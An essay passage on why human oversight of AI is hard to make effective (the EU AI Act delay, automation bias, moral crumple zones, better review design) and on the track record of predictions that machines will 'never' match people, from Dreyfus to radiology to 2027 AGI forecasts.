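Laws and codes can require a person to be in charge, but they do not establish a limit in principle on what machines can do. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour doesn't show that cars can't go faster. Similarly, a rule that only a judge may sentence a prisoner makes the judge necessary for a lawful sentence unless people change the law, but it doesn't show that software would choose worse sentences.

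From 1865, British law required someone to walk ahead of every steam locomotive on a public road, at first carrying a red flag, to warn riders and horses. The walker was useful while horses were not yet used to engines, but also limited the locomotive to walking pace. Parliament dropped the requirement for light motor vehicles in 1896.

The EU has already postponed Article 14 once, before it applied. The European Commission said the technical standards were not ready. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the delay was "not about backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentions reports that large technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and that the US government had raised concerns. When EU governments approved the delay in June, Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones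 high-risk obligations* that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only bought itself time. The oversight duties remain, so the delay is evidence that such laws can change under pressure, not that they will disappear.

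Competition adds to the pressure. A company that pays people to check its AI system's work may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't. In war, an army that requires human approval before its weapons act may lose to one that doesn't. Each side might prefer that everyone keep people in charge, but be unwilling to do so alone. That is why Leo wants international institutions and Suleyman called on AI companies to coordinate.

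Prohibitions can nevertheless last when people care enough about them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and cloning a human may well be possible. Many countries have banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have done it in the three decades since. However, human cloning offers little commercial or military advantage, while autonomous machines could offer a great deal of both.

### What a supervisor can control

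A person may have the right to decide but little influence on what happens. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Straits Times column that first appeared in the Financial Times, describes three difficulties.

One problem is speed. Military AI systems can sort through huge amounts of data, greatly increase the number of possible targets, and cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds. Office workers face a milder version of the same problem. If a system produces 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, a single reviewer has 48 seconds for each, even without breaks. The column cites an eight-month study of a US technology company where generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

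*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Drivers have followed their navigation systems into rivers. In a simulated emergency, students followed a robot away from the fire exits.

An experiment at Volvo Cars shows how strong this tendency can be. Volunteers drove on a test track in a car that steered and braked for itself. The researchers had explained the system's limits and told the drivers they were responsible for supervising it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour of nearly faultless driving, the car headed for a stationary car or a large bag that it would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) let it crash. They were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it.

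This is a serious problem for rules that rely on a supervisor's attention, because supervisors get less practice as the machine improves. If the office system above is wrong once in 1,000 cases, its reviewer will see fewer than one mistake a shift. Adewumi and colleagues list blind trust among their reasons for requiring human oversight, but an overseer who trusts the system blindly may not notice its mistakes either. Overseers can also make results worse by intervening at the wrong moments, as in many experiments with human–AI teams.

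The third difficulty is that responsibility becomes blurred. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. This protects the technology and its makers, even if they gave the operator little real control.

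In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to watch the road from the driver's seat, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators listed the driver's distraction first among the causes. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency among them.

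Vasquez neglected a clear duty, so some of the blame was fair. But punishing Vasquez did nothing to make the next driver more alert. If a company can satisfy the law by naming a supervisor, it may have less reason to improve the system. The column in The Straits Times concludes that a system that only seems to be under human control can be more dangerous than one that obviously isn't.

### Designing better oversight

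Oversight can still be useful despite these failures. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and The Straits Times describes how airlines learned from accidents. Airlines train pilots in how each automatic mode works and can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills.

Some airport X-ray machines occasionally add a false image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. This gives screeners something to find even on days when nobody brings a weapon, and lets their managers measure how many of the false images they miss. A bank could similarly plant mistakes among its AI system's decisions to test the people who review them. It could also ask these reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's answer.

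Reviewers also need enough time and the freedom to disagree. In the example of the 600 recommendations, the company could employ more reviewers, or check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. An employee who gets into trouble for every delay will soon stop overruling the machine, whatever the law allows. Article 14 partly addresses these problems because it names automation bias and requires two separate checks of some identifications. But a warning about over-reliance may not be enough, because the drivers in the Volvo experiment had also received warnings.

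People can also exercise authority before or after a system acts. A commander can limit a weapon to a certain area beforehand, and an official can spend an hour on an appeal against a loan refusal that software issued in a fraction of a second. But an appeal cannot undo a missile strike. When a decision is irreversible and leaves no time for human thought, people can control it only by setting limits in advance or by not using the machine at all.

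## Past predictions of "never" and current forecasts

How urgent such limits are depends on what machines will soon be able to do, and people have made confident predictions about that since the 1950s. Some said machines would never do things they now do every day, while others said machines would do things within ten years that ended up taking forty.

### Dreyfus on rules and know-how

The most influential sceptic was the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, asked him to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND released Dreyfus's report despite Newell and Simon's objections.

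Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described three human abilities that he thought programmers could not reproduce:

- *Fringe consciousness* is staying dimly aware of many things without examining each one. A chess player may sense that one side of the board looks weak before considering any particular move.
- *Essence/accident discrimination* is telling what matters in a problem from what doesn't.
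- *Ambiguity tolerance* is understanding a vague remark well enough for the purpose, without going through everything it could mean.

He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that two of them depend on these abilities. He wrote that significant progress on those two "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the human brain.

Dreyfus revised the argument several times over the next 25 years. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he explains that he came to think of common sense as mostly *know-how*, a skill in dealing with things and people, rather than a store of facts. It depends on a person's interests, feelings and body. To give it to a computer as facts and rules, programmers would have to spell out what it is like to be a human being, which he thought hopeless.

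His brother Stuart supplied an account of how people acquire skills. In chess it goes roughly like this:

1. A beginner follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as how many pieces each side has.
2. With experience, the player recognises features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side.
3. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever bears on it.
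4. A proficient player sees where the position is heading, and the important features stand out.
5. An expert sees immediately what to do.

Dreyfus saw no reason to think that experts still unconsciously follow the rules they learned as beginners. He pointed out that someone who learned to cycle with training wheels isn't still riding on invisible ones.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

He was largely right about the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for the computer to apply. These programs did well in small artificial settings but could not understand simple children's stories, because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write that common sense down. Decades later, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements but still fell far short of a child's general understanding.

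The claim about needing a different sort of computer was wrong, since today's neural networks run on digital chips. The exact rules these chips follow are for multiplying and adding numbers. Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt that programmers could write down skills such as chess strategy or conversation, but a computer can learn them without anyone writing down the rules.

By 1992 Dreyfus recognised that the older, rule-based approach to AI had not been proved incapable of general intelligence, saying that "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof". He claimed instead that this research programme had reached a dead end, which is a claim about a current limit, and he welcomed neural networks as an alternative to rules.

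Dreyfus still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and something like a human body. Language models count against this, since they have neither and can discuss a children's story sensibly. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that they picked up a human sense of relevance at second hand, from text written by people with bodies. Even if so, a machine can acquire much of this sense without a body of its own. Dreyfus's argument is more persuasive for manual skills, which text describes poorly. Jaeger's work on relevance realization also continues the argument.

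### The chess episode

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Dreyfus reported the defeat and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was describing the programs of 1965. He did not say that computers would never play chess, although people often remember him as saying so.

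It soon went out of date. In 1967 Seymour Papert of MIT arranged a game between Dreyfus and Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack, which Dreyfus lost. A computing bulletin reported in a headline that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Papert also drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties, as Dreyfus had suggested.

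Dreyfus complained in print that he had never ruled out chess programs. He was correct, but his theory did suggest that the best human players would stay ahead. His 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, listed chess among the games too large to search completely, in which people rely on insight to decide what to examine. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. It had some expert knowledge, but nothing like the insight Dreyfus described. He may have been right about how grandmasters think but wrong that a machine would need to think that way to beat them.

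### Three other predictions

In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. A reader knows that this pen is a small enclosure for children because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. The computer would need an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Language models, trained on far more text than any encyclopaedia contains, now interpret the sentence correctly.

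The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. Hofstadter accepted in the 1990s that chess required less thought than he had supposed.

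In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004, the best entrant in a robot race across the Mojave Desert, which had no oncoming traffic, covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. By 2010, Google was testing self-driving cars in ordinary Californian traffic with people ready to take over, and Waymo's taxis now turn left across oncoming traffic with nobody at the wheel.

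Levy and Murnane avoided the word "never". They may have been right that nobody would find a complete set of rules for turning left, since engineers relied heavily on machine learning instead. All three predictions assumed that a machine would have to use a particular method, either one people already knew how to program or one that resembled human thought.

### Promises that came too early

Optimists have a poor record too. In his 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would win the chess championship and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. Whether and when the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important, but one candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996.

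In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 they were still far from that. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". Dreyfus recalls that by 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Part of the trouble was that people mistook easy successes for hard ones. Dreyfus gives the example of Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Pappus of Alexandria had published the same proof in about 300 AD, but a leading scientist praised it as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Gelernter predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but it took about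 sixty.

Early machine translation followed the same course. Researchers quickly built automatic dictionaries, and many concluded that good translation was close. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on it over ten years, but the problems that remained were much harder than the ones already solved.

### Radiologists

The most quoted failed forecast of recent years is Geoffrey Hinton's. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

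*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over that decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, 7,469 vacancies were advertised, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

Hinton's prediction about scans was more accurate than his prediction about jobs. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) says that some of these tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes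 better.

Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake. When radiologists could interpret scans faster and more cheaply, hospitals ordered more scans. Hinton had also based his view of the whole profession on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted images. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.

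Payment rules also help to protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. A hospital that let software read its scans alone would lose this income, however accurate the software was.

European rules allow software to read some scans alone. In September 2026 a Berlin company, Vara, announced the first European clearance for AI that can close a breast-screening case without a radiologist. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the software may report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, but at least one radiologist must still read each of the others. European programmes have two people read every screening mammogram, and Vara says about 97% turn out to be normal, so nearly all of that work goes into images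 with nothing wrong.

This is task autonomy for a limited but large part of the work. It does not yet show that the arrangement works well in practice. Vara's main study, of 461,818 women, tested a different way of using the software. Each country will decide whether to adopt the new arrangement. Vara has added a monitoring system that returns a clinic to full human reading if the equipment or results drift outside set limits.

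Some radiologists have made a "never" claim of their own. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Ángel Morales says that clinical judgement cannot be automated because it requires weighing symptoms, history and risks to decide what matters. He also says that European law does not let AI make clinical decisions by itself, although Vara obtained its clearance under existing European rules. Such judgement is much of what radiologists now do, but Morales gives no reason why a machine with access to the same patient records could never do it.

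### Whether "never" is bound to fail

People who expect machines to replace human workers often argue that critics said "never" about chess, translation and driving, were wrong each time, and so will be wrong again. This record is some evidence against new predictions of "never", because the failed ones usually rested on someone's inability to imagine how a machine could do a task. A new prediction with no better support deserves little confidence.

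But the record is biased against predictions of "never". Simon's ten-year forecast failed when the ten years ran out. A prediction of "never" has no deadline, so it can be proved wrong but not right. Suppose people make 100 such predictions, of which 60 are true and 40 false, and machines have so far disproved 30. Anyone who looks only at the settled cases will find that "never" was wrong all 30 times, even though most of the predictions are true.

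People also remember past predictions selectively. They repeat the bold, famous and embarrassing ones and drop the qualifications. They turn Levy and Murnane's "hard to imagine" into "impossible", and Dreyfus's report on the chess programs of 1965 into a prediction. People also retell failed optimistic predictions when it suits them. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that technology executives brought up radiology several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and that a White House paper on AI and the economy used it too. A headline can also overstate the evidence. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets Hinton's prediction beside a shortage of 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those workers are the technologists who take the images, not the doctors Hinton was talking about.

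Some claims of "never" have stood for a long time. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible still stands in the weaker sense that nobody has built a system that clearly disproves it.

Failed predictions cannot refute a sound proof, because if its premises are true and each step follows, its conclusion is true. Mistaken claims about chess or translation, for example, do not make the halting problem solvable. They could only give someone a reason to check a supposed proof more carefully. Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem works because the proof shifts without justification from human behaviour to arbitrary data, and the objection would still work if every earlier sceptic had been right.

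### How many experts say "never"

At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking about half a century of AI research, attendees took an informal poll on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". Simulating every aspect is a demanding standard, and someone could answer "never" while expecting machines to do every job.

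In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people, mostly AI researchers, about a more practical milestone, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked by what year the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents could also answer "never". Only 4.1% answered "never" for the 50% chance, so few thought such a machine would probably never exist. For the 90% chance, 16.5% did, but this means only that they thought the chance would never get that high.

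In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 25% said "never" and 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away. "Never" was a minority view in each of these surveys, but they asked different groups about different things, so they can't show that belief in it has declined.

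A 2025 survey by the same association found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current methods, but people sometimes quote the result as if three-quarters of experts doubted AGI itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large panel's answers, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

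The panel's much-quoted date of 2050 is the median answer to a second question, about when this would happen if it happens before 2100. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

The 80% figure also leaves a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, but this is different from the share of experts who doubt that it will. If every expert had answered 80%, the median would be the same, yet all of them would think AGI likely this century. The published medians do not show how many experts gave less than even odds, and even those who did might expect AGI after 2100, for example in 2150.

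Such forecasts can become outdated quickly. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives a much earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a *superhuman AI researcher* as the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the best human team in the world and no AI. On 10 November they wrote that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at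 virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report that METR had published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7, and tried several ways of extending the trend:

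| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
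| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the figure of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Most rely on information about one company, and some rely on what its staff say about their own productivity. METR's report is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it could help competitors.

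OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some separate support. The company estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

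The forecasters have also changed their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that members of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their dates had barely moved. At that time, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but such a large surprise suggests that the model, METR's estimate or both were badly wrong.

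Other people who follow the field closely are somewhat more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the report, and has said that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

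Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are about different abilities. An AI could replace a company's researchers well before it outperformed lawyers and architects at an affordable price. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But the forecasters still disagree. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of an ability similar to or greater than the panel's version of AGI before 2028, while the panel's medians imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

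If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, AI companies will no longer need people to do their research, although they may still need them for other things. If it doesn't, the forecast will have failed, as Simon's did. That would not mean that people will always be needed, just as the lack of a computer chess champion in 1967 did not mean that there would never be one.
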